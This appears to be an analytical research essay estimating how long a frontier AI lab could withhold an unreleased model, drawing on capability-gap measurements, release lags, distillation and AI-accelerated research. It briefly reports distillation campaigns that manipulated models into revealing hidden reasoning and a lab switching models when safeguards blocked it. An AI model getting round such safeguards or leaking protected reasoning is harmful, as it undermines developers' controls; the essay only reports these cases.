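AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. The second was a simulated company network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model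 seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even at release.

These results suggest that open-weight models have more trouble with long attacks than with the individual skills those attacks require. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and a model may get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

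AISI's overall range of four to seven months measures the lag on the day an open-weight model came out. A daily average like Epoch's would be somewhat longer, because it would include the wait for the next open-weight model.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses Epoch's cybersecurity index and finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar lag of 5.7 months from a Lyptus Research study, which measured the length of the tasks a model could complete by how long they take humans. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts.

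Around March or April 2026, six or seven months before October, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

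The lag can mislead anyone who cares about one capability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A model that can do this is dangerous, and valuable to some buyers, even if a much better closed model exists.

Estimates for other kinds of work fall in a similar range. On Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months on METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

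### The gap between Chinese and American models

Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so people often use the US–China gap and the open–closed gap interchangeably. Epoch AI says the two closely resemble each other, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed. But it estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, while the open-weight lag averaged about three months over nearly the same period.

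One cause is the matching rule. In the US–China study, Epoch counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. This rule is stricter than the 5% rule when the scores are uncertain by several points, as they usually are. Kimi K2.6 was 1.85 points below Gemini 3 Pro in the May edition, so under the one-point rule its lag at release would be 154 days, the same as under the strict rule.

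The other cause is Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models during this period. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For a few weeks open-weight models did not trail closed ones, but Chinese labs were still behind. The longest US–China gap came earlier, when Chinese developers did not match GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

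The US–China figure is therefore useful for comparing the two countries, but it can serve as an estimate of the open-weight lag only as long as Chinese labs publish the best open-weight models.

### Whether the gap is closing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind, and in May 2026 that they were four months behind. Its newsletter described the gap as "widening slightly", but the evidence for this is thin. The October calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the May figure is well within that interval. One estimate also covers nearly three years and the other only five months. Epoch changed its method too. In October it measured how long open-weight models took to reach each level of the ECI and averaged over the levels, whereas in May it averaged over days.

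The gap narrowed in AISI's cyber tests. The open-weight models it tested from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind, compared with four to seven months for the 2026 models. By contrast, the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests.

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, offer an account that would explain why these trends disagree. They argue that the gap opens and closes in cycles. A closed lab finds a new way to make models better and jumps ahead, other labs work out what it did, and open-weight models catch up until the next discovery. They divide the history of language models into three eras and give each era its own benchmarks:

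| Era | Closed model that set the mark | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | more than a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks using tools) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

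They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. It has clearly fallen, but the latest drop, from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6, was 29% to 44%, which is less than half. Three eras are also very few to base a trend on, and they chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. Open-weight models still trail after catching the model that opened an era, because closed labs keep improving. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7.

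The cycle is still a useful idea because it means that an average taken late in an era will understate how far ahead a lab could get by discovering something new. A lab with such a discovery also has the most to gain from withholding its best model.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extended the trend in a straight line until it reached zero on the date in his title. He did not trust the result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately.

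Events in the autumn of 2026 went against the forecast. On 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and two points behind Claude Fable 5, according to the Mozilla figures in Tom's Hardware. Fable 5 had been on sale for 84 days by then, so the lag on the index that Dborin used was still at least 12 weeks. In October Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber. On 11 November, three weeks before the predicted date, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

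Mozilla's growth rates are also a poor basis for predicting when open-weight models will overtake closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would make up their 4.4-month lag and take the lead in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the bigger problem is that it is easier to catch up than to lead. An open-weight developer can learn from what the frontier labs have already done, including by distillation, but it loses that advantage once no lab is ahead of it.

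### Which figure to use

The estimates disagree mostly because they measure different things, so an average of them would not mean much. The right one depends on the question:

| Question | Lag |
|---|---|
| How old is the closed frontier that open-weight models have roughly reached? | 4 months, or 6 if the open-weight score must be higher |
| How long after a closed model's release will an open-weight model outscore it? | 8 to 9 months, from two cases |
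| How far behind are open-weight models on tests that are hard to train for? | 8 to 10 months |
| How far behind are they on cyberattacks? | 6 to 7 months |
| How far behind are Chinese labs? | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |

Eight to nine months is the best starting point for estimating the longest a lab can withhold a general-purpose model, because it measures the time from a particular model's release to the first open-weight model that beats it. Four months is a reasonable lower figure for customers who would accept a slightly worse model. A lab that sells mainly to software companies may face a shorter lag if Dborin's coding figures are right, while a lab whose customers need reliable work on unfamiliar problems can expect a longer one.

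## From a measured gap to a withholding window

The lags measured so far all start on the day a lab released a model. A lab considering withholding a model has to count from an earlier date, the day the model becomes usable. To convert a measured lag into a withholding window, we need to know how long labs usually take to release a model once it is usable.

### The formula

The calculation uses four lengths of time:

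- **G** is the public gap between the leader and the rival when both release as they usually do.
- **r_L** is the leader's usual release lag.
- **r_F** is the rival's usual release lag (F for follower).
- **r_F'** is the lag the rival chooses this time, which may be shorter or longer than usual.

Suppose the leader has a usable model on day 0. It would normally release the model r_L later, and the rival would release its own G after that, at r_L + G. Since the rival normally takes r_F to release a model, it must have finished this one at G + r_L − r_F. That is the internal gap. The rival then takes r_F' to put its model on sale, which ends the withholding window, W:

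W = G + r_L − r_F + r_F'

In the earlier example, the public gap was three months, Lab A's release lag was two months, and Lab B's was one month, so the window is 3 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 5 months. If Lab B had put its model on sale the day it finished, the window would have been four months.

When the rival behaves as usual, r_F and r_F' cancel out and W = G + r_L. The leader would have spent r_L getting the model ready for sale anyway, so the extra time it gains by withholding is G. Anyone can work out G from release dates, while release lags are mostly secret. A wrong guess about r_L changes the estimate of W but not the estimate of the extra time.

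The formula assumes that the rival finishes its model on the same date whether or not the leader releases. If the rival would have learned from the leader's product, withholding slows the rival down and lengthens the window.

The internal gap can also be negative, which means the lab that released first was not the leader. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. If OpenAI's release lag was more than 23 days longer than Google's, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 Pro before Google had Gemini 3 Pro. A public gap of about three weeks doesn't show who was ahead unless we know both labs' release lags fairly well.

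### How long labs take to release a model

The longest known lags are from older models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release and used it internally for about six. A rival matched it 352 days after release, so the window for GPT-4 was about a year and a half. For o1, Buck counts ten months before release, which is an upper limit. A rival matched o1-mini 130 days after its release, which gives a window of up to 14 months.

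Lags seem to have shrunk since then. Buck says that, because of competition, AI companies now tend to deploy models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, but it published test results one month after it began using the model internally, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do.

The best-dated recent case comes from an outside investigation of Anthropic. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment covers three unreleased models under codenames. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports when their training runs finished:

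| Model | Training finished |
|---|---|
| Model 2 | July 2026 |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 |

A few days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Zvi identifies them as a variant of Model 3 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Epoch AI had scored Fable 5.2 by 11 November. So the release lag was at least five weeks (if training finished at the end of September and the release came right after METR's report) and at most about three and a half months (if training finished at the start of August).

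This is a substantial drop from GPT-4, even compared with GPT-4's six months of internal use. That is a fairer comparison than the full seven months, which run from the end of pretraining and include the post-training that made GPT-4 usable, because METR's dates are for completed training runs.

It is also unclear whether customers got the same model. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Zvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released version to stay under a threshold in its own safety policy. He offers no direct evidence, but if Anthropic did this, it released most of Model 3's capabilities and withheld those most useful for building its successor.

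No comparable dates are available for OpenAI or Google in 2026. A release lag of about two months is a reasonable guess for a leading lab, but this is based mainly on one model from one company.

### How far public models trail internal ones

People often use two published estimates to describe the gap between the models labs have and the ones they sell. Both are judgements rather than calculations.

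Buck, writing on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses, without much confidence, that working inside an AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. But he is estimating the value of everything an employee learns that would help make AI go well, including how the company trains its models to behave and how its managers react to bad news. He thinks early knowledge of what new models can do is a less important part. His figure is therefore not a measured release lag, although it is close to the lag for Model 3.

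In June 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos models were not yet on general sale, *Model access for third-parties* forecast that public models would probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The paper expects governments to play a larger part in release decisions and to act slowly, and more powerful models to need more testing and safeguards. Labs' need for revenue and their ability to speed up their own tests would push the other way, but the paper expects these effects to be weaker.

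The distance between public and internal models is usually longer than the release lag. If a lab finishes a new model every two months and releases each one two months later, customers have a two-month-old model on release day. Just before the next release, that model is four months old, and the lab has finished two better ones. The average distance is therefore three months, although the release lag is always two. A forecast of a three- to six-month distance is thus compatible with release lags of two or three months.

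If a leading lab withheld each model until a rival sold something comparable, its release lag would equal the whole window. If the window is around five months, customers would always be at least that far behind what the lab was using internally.

### What is known about the unreleased models

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it used the model heavily for coding, long tasks and generating data, and had no current plans to release it. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the report also mentions a less capable Model 1.

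Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, depends on the test. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored 162.79 and Mythos 5 scored 161.29, according to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this 1.5-point gap is only about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The company's human researchers scored 85%, according to 新智元.

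Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to train it in the general skills that customers want. The research test may also be noisy, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than the older Mythos Preview, at 54.8%. Either way, a rival could match Model 2 on a general index within weeks and still have no model as useful for AI research.

Whether Anthropic was withholding a product at all is also debatable. The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. A model like that has no normal release date to delay. Customers who already had Fable 5 may also not have lost much by going without Model 2.

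OpenAI has an unreleased model that is strong at mathematics. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical results in October, along with partial progress on some famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

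On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mills says Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version, but his announcement didn't say which version, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released the proof as code that a computer can check step by step. According to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the check successfully and knew of at least three others who had. Experts still need to confirm that the code states the right problem.

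Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Her sources are unnamed and gave no scores. In his account of Anthropic, Zvi describes Model 4 and the newly released Mythos 5.2 as reasonably close in capability, which suggests a smaller gap. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

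METR also found traces of a much older case, an Anthropic model labelled "Unreleased 2022". This fits an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, although it doesn't show how capable the unreleased model was. It took more than four years for an outside organisation to confirm that the model existed.

### What the dates show about the internal gap

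Announcements like these may not show which lab is ahead internally. In August, Anthropic said an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. OpenAI's collection of results followed in October, and the claimed Riemann proof in November. These dates could be read as a race with a gap of a month or two.

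An announcement gives only the latest date by which a lab had the model. Engadget reports that Alpöge worked on his proof for six weeks, so if he used the same model throughout, Anthropic had it by about 9 October. Anthropic could have had it since the summer, and OpenAI could have had its mathematics model for months before October. Based on these dates, either lab could have been ahead, by almost any amount. To put a bound on the internal gap, we would also need evidence that one of the labs did not have a comparable model on some earlier date.

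A proof is also a poor substitute for a test score because it depends on which problem people chose, how much computing power they used and how much they contributed themselves. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude overtook him near the end. If OpenAI has no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that may be because it put its effort elsewhere.

Announcement dates can be a misleading measure of the gap between labs, as the September results show. On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on closely related fluid equations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge did this work in a personal capacity, so the apparent zero-day gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence about Anthropic's internal models. The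 two sides were also disputing credit, and one may have timed its announcement to the other's.

The announcements make a very long internal lead in mathematics less likely. Labs gain so much prestige from solving famous problems that they have little reason to withhold a solution. If either company had been a year ahead, it would probably have had such results to announce long before the other did. This is weak evidence that the gap was a matter of months.

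Dates for completed training runs, like METR's, are much more useful than announcements because they give a beginning as well as an end. If an outside organisation had the same access to two labs and gave their models the same tests, it could calculate the internal gap directly. So far METR has published such dates for only one lab, and it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

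### A baseline for late 2026

The estimate below combines the public gaps between leading labs with the release lags above. It assumes that the rival behaves as usual.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public gap, G (months) | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Leader's release lag, r_L (months) | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **Withholding window, W (months)** | **2.5** | **5** | **7.5** |
| Extra time beyond a normal release (months) | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

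The low value of G is the median wait if a rival within one ECI point counts as a match, and the middle value is the median wait if the rival must score at least as high. A quarter of the waits since early 2024, excluding GPT-4's, were longer than the high value. The low and high release lags are the ends of the range for Model 3, rounded, and the middle one is a guess. The outer columns are fairly extreme because they need both inputs to be low or both to be high.

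In the middle case, a leader that finished a model on 1 December 2026 would normally release it on 1 February 2027. A rival would sell something comparable on 1 May. The leader could use the model alone for five months, but only the last three would result from withholding it.

These figures change a good deal if the rival doesn't behave as usual. The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time, with the rival's usual release lag also set at two months.

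| Input changed | From | To | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's release lag | 1 month | 3.5 months | 4 to 6.5 |
| Public gap | 1.5 months | 4 months | 3.5 to 6 |
| Rival's lag this time | released the day it is finished | closed rivals never sell | 3 to 10.5 |

The length of the window depends most on when the rival decides to release. A rival in a hurry can save only the two months it would normally spend on testing and preparation. That would leave the leader with a three-month window, including one month gained by withholding. A rival that waits can extend the window by much more. If no closed lab sells a comparable model, the window lasts until an open-weight developer releases one. Based on the two completed waits for open-weight models, that would be eight to nine months after the leader's normal release date, or about ten and a half months after the leader finished the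 model.

The baseline could also be out of date, because it takes G from past releases and the leading labs may no longer be improving at the same pace. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Measured on the AECI, the speedup is 1.9 times. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could mistake the faster pace for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

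If a leader improves twice as fast as its rivals, each month adds a month to the gap, because the rivals need another month to cover the extra ground. A three-month lead would grow to nine months after half a year. But METR examined only Anthropic, and other labs may have sped up just as much. Anthropic's disappointing third quarter, when competitors' models seemed better in practice, is a sign that at least one of them kept up.

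Faster progress also makes each month of withholding worth more. At 1.9 times the old pace, customers two months behind miss as much progress as customers nearly four months behind did before October 2025. *Model access for third-parties* gives a more extreme example from a forecasting model, in which the best internal system of February 2029 speeds up software research by a factor of 84, while a system three months older speeds it up by a factor of only nine.

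### The chance of still being alone

A lab deciding whether to withhold a model would want to know how likely it is that a rival turns up early. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that a rival is equally likely to release a match in any month, however long the leader has already waited. If the median wait is three months, the chance that nobody has matched the leader halves every three months:

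chance of still being alone after t months = (1/2)^(t/3)

Six months after the leader's normal release date, there is a 25% chance that no rival has caught up. The count starts on that date because the waits in the record start there. If the leader normally releases a model two months after finishing it, it would have a 25% chance of still being alone eight months after finishing.

The record gives a way to check the assumption. Leaving out GPT-4 and the unfinished wait for Fable 5, there are 16 waits since early 2024:

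| Months after release | Chance of no match, at a constant rate | Share of past models with no match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 88% (14 of 16) |
| 2 | 63% | 63% (10 of 16) |
| 3 | 50% | 50% (8 of 16) |
| 4 | 40% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| 6 | 25% | 6% (1 of 16) |

The constant rate fits well for the first three months, but after that it overestimates how long the lead will last. Each rival is already working on its next model, so the longer it has been since their last releases, the closer the next is likely to be. A leader that has been unmatched for four months should expect a match sooner than the formula implies.

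The sample is small, though, and it leaves out GPT-4, which no rival matched for almost a year. A lab that has found something its rivals don't yet understand may be in a position more like OpenAI's in 2023, and 25% could be too low for it. For an ordinary improvement, the chance of still being unmatched six months after a normal release date is probably closer to one in ten.

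## How withholding changes the race

These waits all come from years when the leading labs sold their models within months of finishing them, so rivals could study each new model while building their own. Withholding a model could slow rivals by denying them that chance, while using it internally could speed up the leader's own research. The gap could then grow larger than any on record.

### What rivals take from a model on sale

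A rival can distil a released model, copy features that customers like, or use the model to help with its own research. It can also learn that a new method works, which helps it decide where to focus its effort.

The strongest body of evidence concerns distillation, and it consists mainly of accusations by American labs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and says Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen models.

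Many of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Reasoning is better training material than a bare answer because it shows how the model reached that answer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hide it from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active since early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to people connected with Moonshot, and that Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.

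Some labs also used Claude as a research tool. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to develop training environments and work on model design, and that Z.ai used it to write practice tasks, filter training data and grade other models' answers. A leader that withholds its best model denies rivals this help as well.

The accusers have a commercial interest in the subject. An exchange count also shows how much data a lab took, but not how much its models improved. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

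### How much distillation is worth

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation could let labs get close to the frontier with several times less computing power than the leaders, though probably not ten times less.

The evidence for "several times" is patchy. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller Qwen models, it reduced the pretraining needed several-fold as measured by GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and more than a hundredfold as measured by a mathematics test. A lab that wanted a model only for mathematics would therefore gain far more than one that wanted a good general model. The openly documented Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on the effect of distillation.

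Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations, is more sceptical. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. But it doubts that distillation is crucial to how well Chinese labs train their models, and notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at problems. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and a rival can't use another model's attempts instead.

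The same article says the benefit would be hard to measure in months. The rate at which labs learn to do more with the same chips still allows a rough conversion. An older estimate is that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given level falls threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, counting all stages of training, it fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

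Suppose distillation saves a follower a factor of three. Ordinary progress delivers the same saving in a little under five months at 16 times a year, and in just over three months at 60 times a year. Losing distillation entirely would therefore set the follower back by three to five months. The delay could be longer, because some of the models behind MIRI's estimate probably benefited from distillation, and followers would improve more slowly without it.

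Withholding a model would hurt a close rival much less. The accusations concern Chinese labs that are short of chips, but the first lab to match a record-setting model has nearly always been another large American one. Labs with plenty of computing power have less need of a competitor's answers, and Epoch AI notes that they made many of the field's biggest advances, including the first reasoning models.

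### Followers can switch teachers

Withholding a model seems to protect it. Anthropic says all the campaigns in its September report targeted publicly available models, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

But followers can turn to another model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect answers about cyberattacks from Claude Fable and gave up when the model's safeguards interfered. It then switched to another American lab's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. The Information reported, according to IBTimes UK, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. That report rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

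If these accounts are right, when only one leading lab withholds its best model, its followers lose only the difference between that model and the best one they can still access. The leading labs are a few months apart, so that difference is modest. It would be much greater if every leading lab withheld at once.

A lab may also be able to protect a model while selling it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says its system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also acknowledges turning away significant revenue.

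Even if defences against distillation greatly reduce the number of tokens rivals can collect from a released model, the rivals may still get enough to distil it. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek used, and a 99% cut would leave one billion. If defences can sustain a 99% cut, rivals will learn much less from released models, and a lab will have less reason to withhold a model to prevent distillation.

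### What rivals learn without a product

A rival can learn a lot from the news that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after someone showed it could be done. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

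AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a closer parallel to withholding a model. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. DeepMind published the full details on the same day the team published its own results. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, so the outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

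A leading lab that withholds a model but announces its results still helps its rivals. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have publicised mathematical work by unreleased models. Competitors can infer from such announcements that more effort in the same direction is likely to succeed, even without learning how the lab trained its model.

Staff moves and gossip would continue even if the leader said nothing. Buck and Anders say that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that researchers occasionally leak what sounds like important proprietary information. They think gossip might dry up if AI progress became very fast. Epoch AI points out that even after a perfect leak, a rival would still have to do a new training run, which might take three months.

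### How much longer the window gets

If withholding cut a rival's pace to 80% of normal, three months of work would take the rival 3.75 months (3 ÷ 0.8). The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this figure.

This overstates the effect in the five-month baseline, where the leader would normally have released its model in month two and the rival would have finished its own in month three. Withholding deprives the rival of only one month's access. At 80% of its normal pace, the rival needs about five weeks to do that month's work, so the window grows by about a week.

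Withholding a model hurts slower followers more because they would otherwise have longer to learn from it after release. In the two completed cases, open-weight developers passed a closed model eight to nine months after its release. At 80% of their usual pace, they would take between 10 and 11 months. This delay matters most when no closed rival is selling a model and an open-weight release would end the withholding window. The window would then last about a year.

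The loss also accumulates if the leader withholds one model after another. Each year at 80% of its normal pace sets the rival back 2.4 months, so a three-month gap grows to 5.4 months after one year. The rival would need almost seven months to close that gap at its reduced pace.

### What the leader gains from internal use

Suppose the leader finishes a model when a rival is three months behind, then uses it to work at 1.5 times the rival's pace. The rival still needs three months to build an equally good model. The leader's later progress can't delay that date, because the withheld model itself doesn't improve.

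By the time the rival catches up, the leader will have a better model, because it makes as much progress in three months as the rival makes in 4.5. If both labs take two months to release a model, the rival's new model goes on sale in month five. The leader can start selling the model it finished in month three on the same day, so its customers would have no reason to switch to the rival for a better model.

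If this continues for a year, the leader makes 18 months of progress while the rival makes 12. The three-month lead grows to nine months, again measured at the rival's pace.

Someone comparing the two labs at that point could get a different answer, because the rival would need nine months to reach the leader's current level, but the leader would have passed the rival's current level only six months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 distinguishes between these forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. Backward-looking estimates, such as Epoch AI's open-weight lag, would understate the time the rival still needs if the leader was pulling away.

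A lab can sell a model and use it for its own research at the same time. Withholding adds an advantage only if it frees chips that would have served customers, or keeps a useful research tool away from rivals. Even when a model is on sale, its maker may get more out of it than its customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, and can let them read private code or launch training runs. A rival could give a rented model similar access to its own systems, but that would reveal its secrets to a competitor.

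### Whether the speed-up is real

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research has grown during 2026. In April, Epoch AI described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". In July, its *AI software progress* reported that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year before. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is the most direct evidence that research itself has accelerated.

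But more computing power may explain part of that increase. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling.

Faster coding does not speed up a lab's other work. If AI makes half of a lab's work three times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the lab works 1.5 times as fast overall. Even if the first half took no time, the lab would only work twice as fast. Experiments are an obvious candidate for the slow half, since they use most of the computing power that labs buy. Models still fall short on ordinary office work too. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own organisation, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

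Rivals automate their research too. Suppose a lab's pace doubles over a year as its models improve, roughly as METR found at Anthropic, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. When the leader reaches twice its old pace, the rival is at about 1.7 times its own, so the leader is only 1.19 times as fast as the rival. If that ratio held for a year, a three-month lead would grow to a little over five months. The lead would reach nine months, as in the example, only if the rival got much less help from AI than the leader did.

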